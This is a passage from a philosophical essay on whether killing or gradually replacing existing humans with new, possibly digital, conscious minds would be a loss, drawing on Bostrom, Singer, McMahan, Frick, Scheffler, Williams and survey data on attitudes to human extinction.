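Bostrom wants people to explore posthuman ways of living without sacrificing those who already exist. He imagines that the current population, then six billion, could either go on living or be killed instantly and painlessly and replaced with six billion very similar people. He argues that we should strongly resist the exchange because human beings "are not disposable" and it would mean six billion involuntary deaths.

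He also wants enhancement technology to arrive quickly and reach as many existing humans as possible, because about 150,000 people die every day without any chance to become posthuman. Creating posthumans alongside an unchanged human population would fall short of his ideal, and replacing that population with posthumans would be worse.

Bostrom doesn't explain why the newcomers don't make up for the deaths. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer has worked on that question since the 1970s, and he came to it by thinking about farm animals.

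### How far replaceability goes

In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen defended meat eating by remarking that "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". His reasoning was that if nobody ate bacon, nobody would breed pigs. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. According to this argument, if a farmer kills one pig and breeds another, the second pig's pleasant life makes up for what the first has lost.

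Singer points out that Stephen's argument can't excuse factory farming, because the animals' lives there seem to be more of a burden than a benefit to them. The argument also has implications Stephen wouldn't have wanted. If creating happy lives can excuse killing, perhaps we should eliminate most humans to make room for a much larger number of small, happy animals. And whatever holds for pigs should hold for humans at a similar mental level. Singer imagines a society that rears clones as organ donors. The clones owe their existence to the demand for their organs, just as farmed pigs owe theirs to the demand for meat. They never develop beyond the mental level of an infant, and they live happily until someone humanely kills them.

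He nonetheless thinks the argument may be sound for beings that are conscious but not self-aware. Such a being has no desires about its future, so it falls asleep without expecting anything to follow. If someone killed it in its sleep and created another like it, this would be no different, from its perspective, from falling asleep and waking up. A self-aware person, however, may want to finish her studies, have children or go on living. Her death thwarts those desires, and somebody else's birth would not satisfy them.

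The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought this distinction couldn't help a preference utilitarian, who wants to satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. Such a utilitarian already accepts that other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live. Hart asked why new preferences, created to replace that desire, couldn't outweigh it too.

Singer answers by comparing preferences to entries in a ledger. Creating a preference enters a debit, and satisfying it only cancels that debit. We give water to thirsty people, but we don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty to drink. On this model, killing the eight billion leaves eight billion large debits that nobody can clear. The new minds add debits of their own, and at best they can clear only those.

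The ledger view implies that it would have been better if nobody had been born, because everyone dies with some desires unsatisfied and so every life ends with a negative balance. Singer tests this by imagining a universe of several billion people who have love, friendship, meaningful work and great music, but can't satisfy all their desires. On the ledger view, this universe is worse than one with no sentient life. He finds that hard to accept, so he adds a kind of value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, such as the value of pleasure or knowledge. But the lives of new minds would contain that value too.

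McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that this leaves Singer with a dilemma. If the added value can outweigh thwarted desires, then the value in enough new lives can outweigh one person's desire to go on living, and persons are replaceable, though perhaps not one for one. If it can never outweigh them, then it can't outweigh the thwarted desires in an ordinary life, and it is wrong to have children.

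McMahan also rejects the ledger. Thirst fits it fairly well, because we usually want water only on the assumption that we will stay alive. But the desires Bernard Williams called "categorical" give us a reason to stay alive to satisfy them. A woman who wants to finish a novel may be glad to have that ambition, and finishing the novel is a positive good for her. If satisfying a desire only removed a lack, desires could never make anyone's life good. This objection seems right, so Singer can't deny value to the newcomers' satisfied ambitions just because those ambitions are new.

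Singer concedes part of the point in a reply to critics in the National Humanities Center's *Comments on: Taking Life* (2011), where he agrees that credits can outweigh debits. He had claimed only that creating a being with an equally good life doesn't make up for killing one that wants to live, which doesn't show that it is always wrong to kill one being so that another with "a much better life" can replace it. The ledger therefore counts against Like-for-like replacement, and against Wider replacement if the new minds are no better off. It may not count decisively against replacing humans with minds whose lives are far better than ours.

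Singer has changed his mind several times about which beings are replaceable. In *Animal Liberation* (1975) he rejected Stephen's argument because he thought nobody could benefit a being that didn't exist, though he later became less sure. *Peter Singer's Animal Ethics* (Allegri 2025) describes the compromise he offered in the first edition of *Practical Ethics* (1979). We should increase the total happiness of merely sentient beings, even by creating more of them, but for self-aware beings we should consider only those who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. According to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (1995), he dropped this compromise in the second edition because he thought preference utilitarianism could distinguish the two kinds of being without it.

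By the third edition, Singer no longer thought the line was sharp. The philosopher Lori Gruen, commenting on the chapter, argues that killing a cow on her way to greener grass would thwart an interest of hers, even if she has no concept of death. In his reply, Singer accepts that painlessly killing such an animal is wrong, though less seriously wrong than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its own future.

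Singer then moved to hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. In a 2014 book, he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argue that killing humans is usually worse than killing animals because of the grief and fear it causes other people. Zuolo (2016), in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, reads this as a clearer endorsement of replaceability, while McMahan finds the book's discussion inconclusive. Their argument gives no reason to spare people in Bostrom's case, where everyone dies at once and nobody is left to grieve or to fear being next.

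### Counting life-years

The total view, which Singer's compromise applied only to merely sentient beings, can favour killing people and replacing them. Eight billion people with an average of 40 good years left have 320 billion years of life ahead. If someone painlessly killed them and created four billion new minds, each with 100 equally good years, the new minds would have 400 billion years. If nothing else counts, and later generations are the same either way, killing and replacing is better by 80 billion years. In Bostrom's case, where the newcomers are very similar to the dead, the two outcomes are roughly equal.

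The total view favours replacement only if the new minds need space or resources that existing people are using. Otherwise it favours keeping the eight billion and adding the four billion, which gives 720 billion years. Carl Shulman and Bostrom have explored how humans and digital minds might share resources. A utilitarian can also say that any real attempt at replacement would be terrifying, would probably go wrong and would leave the world to people willing to kill billions. These are excellent reasons never to try it, but they don't explain Bostrom's verdict, because in his case the killing is painless and certain to work.

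On a person-affecting view, the eight billion lose 320 billion years and nobody gains anything, because never existing wouldn't have been worse for the four billion newcomers. This would be true even if there were a thousand times as many newcomers.

Someone might look for a position in between, on which both groups count but a loss to an existing person counts for more. Let *w* be the weight of a year that an existing person loses, compared with a year in the life of a newcomer. The four billion newcomers then fail to make up for the killing if

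320*w* > 400

which is true whenever *w* is above 1.25. That is a modest weight, and many people would accept a much larger one. But with any fixed weight, some number of newcomers is enough. If *w* is 10, the loss counts as 3,200 billion years, and 32 billion newcomers with 100 years each would balance it.

The future could easily involve numbers that large. Suppose future generations of humans would otherwise live 100 trillion years in total, and successors would live the same number of years, each one per cent better. The gain would be worth a trillion years of life, about three times what the eight billion people alive today would lose. McMahan gives existing people's interests this kind of priority, but he recognises that large numbers can outweigh it. This is one of his reasons for rejecting every form of utilitarianism.

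### Happy people, neutral lives and the wrong child

A person-affecting view avoids this problem because it gives the newcomers no weight. Jan Narveson's neutrality about making happy people is half of the procreation asymmetry. Under the asymmetry, a couple has no moral reason to have a child just because she would be happy, but they have a strong reason not to have a child whose life would be wretched. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits Narveson with first formulating the pair of claims, in 1967.

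Most people find it plausible that a child's expected happiness gives us no reason to create it, and that a child's expected misery gives us a reason not to. A strict person-affecting view supports only the first claim. If never existing isn't worse for the happy child, it isn't better for the miserable one either. So if eight billion people were replaced by newcomers who spent their whole lives in agony, only the years that the eight billion lost would count on this view. One could reply that a life of agony is bad for the person who lives it, even if it isn't worse for her than never existing. But then a happy life seems to be good for the person who lives it in the same sense, and we need a reason not to count that too.

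Narveson has also defended neutrality by treating morality as a contract, according to Singer on the National Humanities Center's page. On this view, we have obligations only to beings who can reciprocate, so we owe nothing to people who don't exist yet, because they can't make agreements with us. Singer grants that this is consistent, but points out that it also leaves us with no obligations to future generations. Someone who rejected replacement on these grounds would have no moral objection, for future people's sake, to leaving them a ruined planet.

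The philosopher John Broome has a more formal objection to neutrality. Suppose that adding a woman called Clara to the world would leave it exactly as good as it is without her, whether she lives at level 5 or level 6. Then the two worlds that contain Clara must be equally good. But the world where she lives at level 6 is better for her and worse for nobody, so it is better. Adding Clara can therefore be exactly neutral at one level at most, whereas Narveson's slogan suggests that it is neutral across the whole range of decent lives.

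One solution is to say that a world with Clara and a world without her are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. A career in music and a career in medicine might be incomparable in the same way. Clara's life at level 5 and her life at level 6 can then both be incomparable with her absence, even though level 6 is better than level 5.

Unfortunately, this weaker kind of neutrality does not protect existing people. Consider three worlds in which every year of life is equally good:

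| World | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lives to 80 | Never exists |
| B | Lives to 80 | Lives to 40 |
| C | Lives to 70 | Lives to 90 |

In outcome A, Ann exists and Ben doesn't. B adds Ben and leaves Ann's life unchanged. In C, Ben lives fifty years longer than in B, but Ann dies ten years earlier. C seems better than B, because Ben gains more years than Ann loses. B isn't worse than A, since adding Ben is supposed to be neutral. If C were worse than A, B would be too, because B is worse than C. So C can't be worse than A. But Ann loses ten years in C, and the only thing that could make up for her loss is Ben's existence, which was supposed to count for nothing. Broome calls this sort of neutrality "greedy", because adding a life can cancel out a loss to someone else.

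If the reasoning extends to larger losses, adding eight billion newcomers could make Like-for-like replacement no worse than Continuation. A defender of the preservation view can resist this conclusion by denying that C is better than B. That denial is hard to defend when Ann loses ten years and Ben gains fifty, but it gets easier the more Ann loses. Few people would think the world better if Ann died at 20 so that Ben could live to 110 instead of 10.

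The third difficulty is Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. In the version Singer describes, a pregnant woman learns that her fetus has a defect that will make the child's life significantly worse, though still worth living. She could cure it by taking a harmless pill, but doesn't. A second woman, who is not yet pregnant, learns that any child she conceives in the next three months will have the same defect. She could wait, but doesn't. Most people think both women act wrongly, and perhaps equally so. Yet only the first woman's child could have been born without the defect. If the second woman had waited, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child, so she can tell her child that she made no one worse off.

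The problem also arises for whole societies. Singer adapts another of Parfit's cases to climate change. If we keep using the cheapest energy, people a century or more from now will have much worse lives than people would have had under a sustainable policy. But the choice of policy affects who travels where, who meets whom and which children they have. Eventually nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. It is hard to find anything wrong with using the cheap energy if we consider only people who will exist whatever we choose.

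We seem to need some reason to care how well off possible people would be. Singer sees this as a step towards accepting replaceability, but McMahan thinks it is a smaller step than it looks. The second woman will have one child whatever she does, and her choice affects only which child she has, whereas replacing someone means creating an additional person. In Like-for-like replacement, eight billion more people live at some point in history than in Continuation, though the population at any moment is the same.

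To show that the difference matters, McMahan compares saving a twenty-year-old, who will then live to eighty, with creating someone who will live to sixty. Each choice adds sixty years of good life. Even someone who agrees with Parfit about the two women will find it hard to believe that the reason to create the new person is as strong as the reason to save the twenty-year-old. So the non-identity problem refutes a strict person-affecting view, but it doesn't show that creating new people can make up for the deaths of existing ones.

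### Reasons that depend on existence

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, tries to explain both the asymmetry and our judgement about the second woman. He thinks philosophers have failed to reconcile the two because they treat well-being as something to promote. On his account, our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence.

If you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, you have a reason to turn up, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Similarly, we might have a reason to make sure that *if* someone exists, her life goes well. This single principle would explain both halves of the asymmetry. A couple can satisfy it equally well by having a happy child or by having none, but if any child they had would be miserable, they can satisfy it only by not having one.

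The eight billion people already exist, so we have reasons to make their lives go well. We have no matching reason to create four billion minds with longer lives, so the extra 80 billion years don't count in favour of killing anyone.

The principle needs careful wording to give this result. If it required only that whoever exists at a given time be well off at that time, painless killing would satisfy it, since the dead are never badly off. It must cover anyone who exists at any point and require that her whole life go well, counting the loss of any good years she could still have had. That is a reasonable requirement, but it relies on the deprivation account of why death is bad. We need that account to explain why we should keep the eight billion alive, because the principle's conditional form explains only why we needn't create the newcomers.

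The simple principle also doesn't explain why the second woman should wait. Both of her possible children would have lives worth living, so having either would satisfy a requirement that any child's life be worth living. The account therefore needs a comparative principle, such as that a person who is going to have a child should have the one whose life will go better. That principle must also not give people a reason to have children in the first place.

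Critics disagree about how much Frick has achieved. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, call his principle "wide-scope" because it gives us a reason to make the whole if-then statement true. They find his account more plausible than earlier ones, but they also criticise it. Aaron (2022) argues that the analogies philosophers have offered for the asymmetry fail. He also rejects Frick's argument that because we help people for their own sake, we have no reason to create them. A couple who want a child to enjoy her life might reasonably say they are acting for her sake, even before they conceive her.

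The forum post *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick confuses two distinctions. He contrasts reasons that concern valuable states with reasons that concern the people who bear value. At first he describes the former as reasons to bring valuable things into existence, but the post argues that he later uses the term in a different sense. This slip would matter because we can agree that people aren't receptacles for happiness, and that we should care about each of them for her own sake, and still think we have reason to create more of them. The claim that we have no such reason therefore needs its own argument.

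One can reject Frick's argument and still accept the asymmetry. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, offers another explanation of both puzzles. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, distinguishes reasons that can require us to do something from reasons that can only permit it. The suffering in a possible life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, while the happiness in it gives us only a permitting reason to create it. This would explain why having a child who will sometimes suffer, as every child does, can be permissible without being a duty.

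Pummer's distinction raises an awkward question about replacement. If the newcomers' happiness can justify creating them despite their own suffering, can it also justify creating them when eight billion other people would lose their lives as a result? A defender of the preservation view has to say no, and could argue that happiness can justify only the drawbacks of the life that contains it. Ben's good years could then justify his own toothaches but not Ann's early death. This restriction is attractive because Ben gets both the good and the bad in his own life, while Ann gets only the loss.

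### Constraints on killing

McMahan thinks the best way to deny that persons are replaceable is to accept constraints on killing. These constraints forbid killing people even when it would produce a better outcome, unless they have made themselves liable to harm, as a murderer might by attacking somebody. The eight billion as a whole have not made themselves liable, so the constraints forbid killing them in both Like-for-like replacement and Wider replacement, even if the new minds would live longer and there would be many more of them.

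He doesn't think such constraints are absolute. In extreme conditions it could in principle be permissible to replace a person, but he suggests that it may be enough if this never happens in practice. The gain needed to justify killing should presumably rise with the number of victims, so a trillion extra years of life, as in the example of slightly better future generations, may not justify killing eight billion people. Nobody knows what the threshold is, or whether there is one, but if it were 10,000 extra years of life for each person killed, killing eight billion people would require a gain of 80 trillion years.

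McMahan's constraints also vary in strength with an individual's psychological capacities. There may be none against killing a fetus, and those protecting newborn babies and many animals are weak. He accepts that a newborn could be replaceable when her life would be unusually short or bad and it isn't feasible for both her and a better-off child to live. Over a hundred million of the eight billion existing people are under a year old. Most people would think it appalling to kill healthy babies to make room for others, and anyone who thinks it is as wrong as killing adults needs a different basis for the constraint.

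A larger limitation is that a constraint on killing doesn't determine how bad it is when people die. Someone who combined the total view with such a constraint would refuse to kill the eight billion to make way for four billion longer-lived minds. But if a burst of radiation killed them all and the four billion took their place, she would have to consider this an improvement. If she could build a shield, her ranking would give her a reason not to, and the constraint wouldn't oppose this because leaving people unprotected isn't killing them. This is unlikely to be what Bostrom meant when he said that human beings are not disposable.

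McMahan's position handles the radiation case better, because he combines the constraint on killing with extra weight for existing people's interests. If that weight is above 1.25, we should build the shield, even though the four billion would then never exist. But the constraint doesn't apply when the choice is whether to save people. If enough newcomers would exist after the disaster, his reasons to create them could still outweigh his reasons to build the shield, unless he adds a duty of rescue that no number of newcomers can override.

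Gradual succession involves no killing, so a rule against killing doesn't forbid it. A strict person-affecting view also gives little ground for complaint, because the human descendants who would otherwise have been born never exist and so lose nothing, and existing people lose only what they had hoped for from a human future. On the total view, the new minds make up for the missing humans exactly, because they match them in number and well-being.

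## If nobody is killed, is anything lost when humanity gives way to other minds?

In Gradual succession, nobody kills the eight billion people alive today, but new kinds of mind replace their human descendants. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. The difference between survival and extinction seems to be that other people will outlive them, and he asks why that should matter.

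Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, classifies views on whether human extinction would be bad. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. On further-loss views, the absence of humans afterwards is also a loss. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity ended. Gradual succession is a good test of the first two views because it removes nearly everything bad about the way extinction happens.

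### Complaints that actual people could make

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She assesses these reasons using T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Their grounds must concern how the principle would affect them personally. People who never exist can't reject a principle, and the loss of rational life and civilisation isn't in itself a personal ground for rejecting one. She therefore accepts only the reasons about pain, death and trauma.

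Trauma is the only one of these that might apply to Gradual succession. Suppose a man of thirty doesn't want children, but the closing schools and empty playgrounds make him miserable. He has a complaint, but people could meet it only by having children they don't want, and they have much stronger grounds for rejecting a principle that required this. So if people freely stop having children, Gradual succession probably wrongs nobody on this view. It would be different if someone had frightened or deceived them into stopping.

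Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to the premise that never existing can't harm a merely possible person. If it can, the humans who would have lived in Continuation may have a complaint about never existing. That would matter a great deal if humans died out and left nobody behind. But in Gradual succession, just as many new minds come into existence, with lives just as good. These minds would never have existed in Continuation, so by the same reasoning they may have a complaint about that future.

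### The infertility case

The psychological harm might be far worse than a few people's sadness. In his lectures *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argues that much of what we value depends on other people living after us. By "afterlife" he means those people's lives, since he doesn't believe that anyone survives their own death. The lectures became part of his book *Death and the Afterlife*.

He first asks how you would react if you knew an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after you died. But the asteroid would kill everyone you love, which could explain all your horror. So he turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early in this world, yet most people sink into apathy. They even stop wanting sex, and the government, hoping the infertility may be temporary, opens pornography shops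 to revive their interest.

Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" could be right even if some details of the novel are unconvincing. He conjectures only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to do them and stop caring about them. Cancer research is an example, because a cure may be decades away and most of the patients it would help don't exist yet. People who reform institutions or keep up traditions would face similar problems. He suspects that reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might also lose some of its appeal, because we may think of a good life as having a place in a chain of generations. But people would still want relief from severe pain, and they would probably still value their friends.

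If the conjecture is true, we are less selfish than we usually think. Everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon, and we don't treat that as an emergency. In the infertile world, people live just as long as they otherwise would. The only difference is that no new people are born, yet this seems catastrophic. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

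Scheffler argues that self-interest doesn't explain the catastrophe. The last generation would have nobody to grow their food or nurse them in old age, but he thinks we would still be appalled if robots provided all the care. That seems right, and the new minds in Gradual succession could do the same work. Shock might also explain the despair, since the people in the novel grew up expecting humanity to continue. Scheffler thinks that people who had always known they would be the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start, but this is harder to judge. They might choose projects they could finish, such as restoring a garden or learning the cello, and have lives as good as ours while still finding it sad that nobody would follow them.

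People might also be wrong to lose confidence in their activities. Scheffler imagines a drug that makes people believe, falsely, that humanity will go on. We wouldn't expect the drug to restore the point of our work, so we seem to think that the work's value depends on the actual future. We are clearly right about cancer research, but we could be mistaken about other work, such as a historian's study of the Bulgarian army, where Scheffler sees some appeal in both answers. The conjecture therefore shows how much the future matters to us, but not exactly how much value our activities would lose without it.

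### Would other minds do as heirs?

In James's novel, no other minds succeed humanity. Scheffler discusses non-human successors only in a footnote, where he imagines a new species of person suddenly emerging just as humans are about to disappear. We might care whether there are persons of any species, whether there are humans in particular, or whether anyone shares our values and carries on our traditions. If we care about our values and traditions, non-humans who share them might matter to us as much as humans who do, while humans with completely different values would not give us what we care about.

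He thinks the new species might provide some consolation, depending on what it was like and how its history was related to ours. But he doubts we would find this as good as human survival, partly because we want a "personalized relation to the future". If some of the future's inhabitants will remember us or belong to a group we belong to, the future feels less alien, and more like "a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers.

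This doubt is reasonable if the new species appears out of nowhere, but less so in Gradual succession, where the new minds arrive over several decades as the humans die. The last human in a small town might be a woman of ninety whose closest friend for forty years has been one of the new minds. After she dies, her friend will miss her, tell stories about her and look after her apple trees. Scheffler says that relationships with biological descendants aren't the only ones that can make the future feel personal, and his account doesn't seem to require the friend to be human.

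Some projects would pass to the heirs more easily than others. A physicist could leave her problems to minds that might be better at solving them. But a novelist who writes about jealousy needs readers who understand it, and only successors who eat could keep up a religious fast. Cancer research would be pointless if the heirs had no cells. In general, the more alien the new minds are, the fewer human projects they can take over, so the heirs who would add most to the range of minds would also do least for the people they succeed.

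These reasons also depend on who is alive to have them. The philosopher Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging our species' existence are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects the impartial reasons to eventually favour hastening the end instead, which could leave our descendants with a tragic conflict. If he is right about the partial reasons, Gradual succession is worse when its last humans long for human heirs than when they are content with the heirs they have. That is a plausible account of what they lose, but someone who thinks the end of humanity would be a loss even if the last humans were content will want a different kind of reason.

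### Does it matter when humanity ends?

In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), the philosopher James Lenman argues that because humans will become extinct some day whatever anyone does, it makes no difference from an impersonal point of view whether extinction happens sooner or later. Scheffler, who cites the paper, notes that Lenman still finds good "generation-centred reasons" to prefer that it happen later, although other reasons can defeat them. Generation-centred reasons are those that a particular generation has because of its own place in history.

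On the total view, Lenman is wrong about the impersonal point of view, because another thousand happy generations would add a lot of well-being, whether or not they were human.

Another reply to Lenman is that his reasoning would also make it unimportant when a person dies. A woman of forty will die some day, but it still matters greatly whether she dies now or at eighty. It matters because she would lose good years by dying now, and it isn't clear that a species can lose anything in this sense. Each human can have a good or bad life, but there doesn't seem to be anyone whose life is the history of humanity. Lenman can therefore accept that early death is bad for people without accepting that early extinction is bad for humanity.

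Scheffler finds a similar puzzle in the film *Annie Hall*, where nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. The joke works because that won't happen for billions of years. If it were going to happen soon after Alvy's death, he might have a point. We apparently need humanity to last well beyond our deaths, but not for ever. Scheffler isn't sure we have a reason for this, and suspects we just don't know how to think about such long periods.

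The generation-centred reasons would explain the pattern quite well. People alive now need successors to finish what they have begun, and those successors will have projects too and need successors in turn. Every generation would therefore have a reason not to be the last, although one of them has to be. If other minds can take over the projects, being the last human generation would be much easier.

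### Humanity as something worth keeping

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. The first is that we should maximise the number of happy lives, other things equal. The second is that humanity itself has final value, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. The second reason applies directly to Gradual succession, because a new population with equally happy lives would be no substitute for humanity itself.

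The second reason also has different implications from the first. Someone who values the Welsh language wants people to keep speaking it, but needn't think the world gets better every time the number of speakers doubles. Similarly, we could have reason to keep humanity going without having reason to create as many happy humans as possible. A population of a few million might be enough. The idea is similar to Cohen's bias towards keeping existing valuable things, but here the thing to keep is humanity as a whole.

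It also answers Lenman. A medieval fresco will crumble eventually, but nobody thinks this makes it all right to whitewash it today. If humanity has the kind of final value that calls for preservation, the fact that it can't last for ever doesn't justify ending it early.

Even if there is a reason to sustain humanity, it gives couples little or no duty to have children when there are eight billion people, because hardly any couple's decision affects whether humanity survives. The duty would be much stronger for the last few thousand fertile people. Even then, humanity's value wouldn't entitle anyone to force a woman to have a baby, just as the value of Welsh doesn't entitle anyone to force her to speak it at home.

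A harder question is what humanity is. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that many definitions of it already include some of the reasons for valuing it, and that people tend to treat it almost as a corporate entity, independent of the humans who make it up. At the end of his paper, Frick asks what humanity's survival would involve, but he doesn't give a positive answer.

If humanity is valuable for its art, science and moral life, and the new minds have these too, it is hard to say what has been lost. If humanity is instead just the biological species, the new minds can't continue it, but it is not obvious why the species should have final value apart from what its members do and experience. Few people would feel that humanity had been preserved if our descendants had human DNA but were no more reflective than cattle.

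A better answer may be that humanity is a particular history, which each generation inherits and adds to. This would explain why replacements with similar achievements might not make up for its loss. An invented language could be as beautiful and useful as Welsh without continuing it. But a history can continue through large changes, as when Latin gradually became Italian, and it is unclear whether every participant has to be biologically human. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that humanity's "biological and spiritual adventure" seemed worth continuing. The biological part would end with humanity, but the new minds might continue the spiritual part. Bennett regarded his wish for the adventure to continue as a personal preference, not a moral principle.

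### Taking the human side

Someone may want the future to be human because she is human herself, and may not care whether humanity is valuable from an impartial point of view. Critics call this preference speciesism and say it is no better than racism if the new minds are our equals.

Bernard Williams replied to this charge in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He didn't think anything is important to the universe, so he didn't claim that humans are more important to it than other creatures are. In his view, humans are important to humans, and our ethical thinking starts from there. He thought that once we really give up the idea of a cosmic point of view, we also lose the standpoint from which our concern for one another would look like a mistake.

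Williams also thought that the comparison with racism fails. Racists don't usually cite only the fact that somebody is white. They claim that white people are cleverer or more trustworthy, and these false claims serve as rationalisations. But when we help a stranger because she is a human being, we don't need to add a claim about her intelligence. This difference is real but may not be enough, since some nationalists openly favour their own group without further justification, and their frankness doesn't make them right. Williams therefore needs to claim that being human is a better basis for loyalty than race is, not just a more honest one.

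His best-known example is about aliens who are wiser and more benevolent than we are. After considering everyone's interests fairly, they decide it would be best to get rid of us. Some humans might find the aliens' argument convincing and want to help. Williams thought the right question to ask those humans is "Which side are you on?"

In Gradual succession there are no sides in this sense, because the new minds aren't attacking anyone. We can be completely loyal to every living human and still let the new minds inherit the Earth. A person might also be loyal to the species and want it to continue, just as the last member of a farming family might be sorry to leave the land to strangers, even if they will look after it well. But families can adopt, and countries can accept immigrants as citizens. So loyalty to our group doesn't require that its membership always be limited to biological humans.

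Williams's argument also has a limited scope. If humans may favour a human future because they are human, the new minds may favour their own future for the same reason. A human who accepts the argument can reject the charge of arbitrariness and vote for Continuation, but she can't expect an impartial observer to agree that it is better.

### What people say when researchers ask them

Many of these arguments rely on how "we" would feel about the end of humanity. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. A later paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, reports that about 69 and 66 per cent of two American samples, and 70 per cent of a Chinese sample, thought extinction in the next hundred years would be bad. Between 21 and 27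 per cent thought it would be neither good nor bad, and fewer than 10 per cent thought it would be good.

These answers don't show whether people mind the deaths or the lack of anyone afterwards. Schubert and colleagues tried to separate the two with a case adapted from Derek Parfit. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. They asked people who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. The first difference involves four times as many deaths, but only the second includes the loss of humanity's future. They counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

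Different participants read different versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it left people sterile but didn't kill them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, humanity would have a very long future if it survived, one better than today "in every conceivable way". The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

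| Version | British sample (1,251 people) | American sample (855 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23.5 | 18.8 |
| Zebras die | 44.3 | 34.6 |
| People become sterile | 46.6 | 28.8 |
| People die, with a reminder of the long term | 50.3 | 39.5 |
| People die, and survival would bring a wonderful future | 76.7 | 66.9 |

The researchers also gave the first and last versions to 196 Oxford students. Extinction was judged uniquely bad by 37 per cent in the first version and 77 per cent in the last. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the figures were 86 per cent and 95 per cent. These people already believed that preventing extinction was extremely important, so their answers show that the question detects a real difference in outlook, but not that the outlook is correct.

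The sterilisation version is the closest to Gradual succession, because nobody is killed. It roughly doubled the percentage in Britain, which suggests the deaths had been distracting many people from the loss of the future. In America the increase was smaller and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.059). Even in Britain, slightly more than half still thought the step from no catastrophe to 80 per cent sterility was worse than the step from there to extinction. They may have been thinking of the billions of people who would be unable to have children they wanted. In Gradual succession, people stop having children by choice, so we can't infer from this experiment what the participants would think of it.

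The version with a wonderful future had the largest effect, but it changed several things at once. In it, war, crime and depression would end if humanity survived, and extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever. Participants might have been objecting to the loss of happiness, culture or humans. Gradual succession involves no loss of happiness and perhaps little loss of culture.

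None of these versions mentions successors. To find out what people think about replacement, researchers could describe a world in which humans stop having children and conscious minds of another kind inherit it. They could vary whether the heirs keep human culture, how happy the heirs are and whether they knew the last humans. If people objected as strongly to happy heirs who kept human culture as to other heirs, that would suggest they care about humans as such.

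A survey could show that an intuition is less common than philosophers assume, or that it changes when people notice something they had overlooked, but even a perfect survey couldn't show who is right. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people who thought harder might be more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and they found that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to hold that view. But reminding people about the long term can also push them towards the answer they think the researchers want. Scheffler's conjecture is even harder to test with a survey, since it is about how people would feel and act in an infertile world, not how bad they think extinction is. He says he is describing only his own attitudes and those of whoever shares them.

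### Heirs with human memories, languages and projects

The new minds in Gradual succession might have a lot in common with us. Suppose one of them speaks Yoruba, has the memories of the woman who taught it, and is finishing the dictionary she was working on when she died. Many of the other new minds have similar memories and projects.

These heirs would satisfy most of the reasons that come from existing people's attachments. The teacher could work on her dictionary knowing that someone would finish it and others would use it. She would also know that someone would remember her, which is much of what Scheffler thinks makes the future feel personal. So people would feel less despair, and therefore less of the trauma that Finneron-Burns counts as a ground for complaint. Lenman's generation-centred reasons would also be much weaker. Some projects would still fail, including medical research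 into diseases that the heirs couldn't get and any project whose sole purpose was to bring up human children.

Whether the heirs would satisfy Frick's reason depends on what humanity is. They would continue human history and preserve much of what is valuable in human culture, but they wouldn't continue the species. A follower of Williams who is loyal to the people who share her language and her past could reasonably decide that the heirs are on her side. If she is loyal to human beings as such, the fact that the heirs speak her language well wouldn't persuade her.

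## Must the new minds be conscious, or continuous with us, to count?

The heir who finishes the Yoruba dictionary might correct the proofs and talk about the woman who taught it without experiencing anything. But in the five futures, the new minds are conscious by stipulation, and most of the arguments so far rely on this.

A chess program, a weather model and a translation system process information in very different ways, and Weitzman's index would give them a high diversity score if we put large distances between them. But a wider range of information processing doesn't guarantee a wider range of experience. If none of the three experiences anything, then on heteric welfarism they add no more variety than three rocks. So we have to decide which systems count before we can use the index.

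### What a mind needs in order to matter

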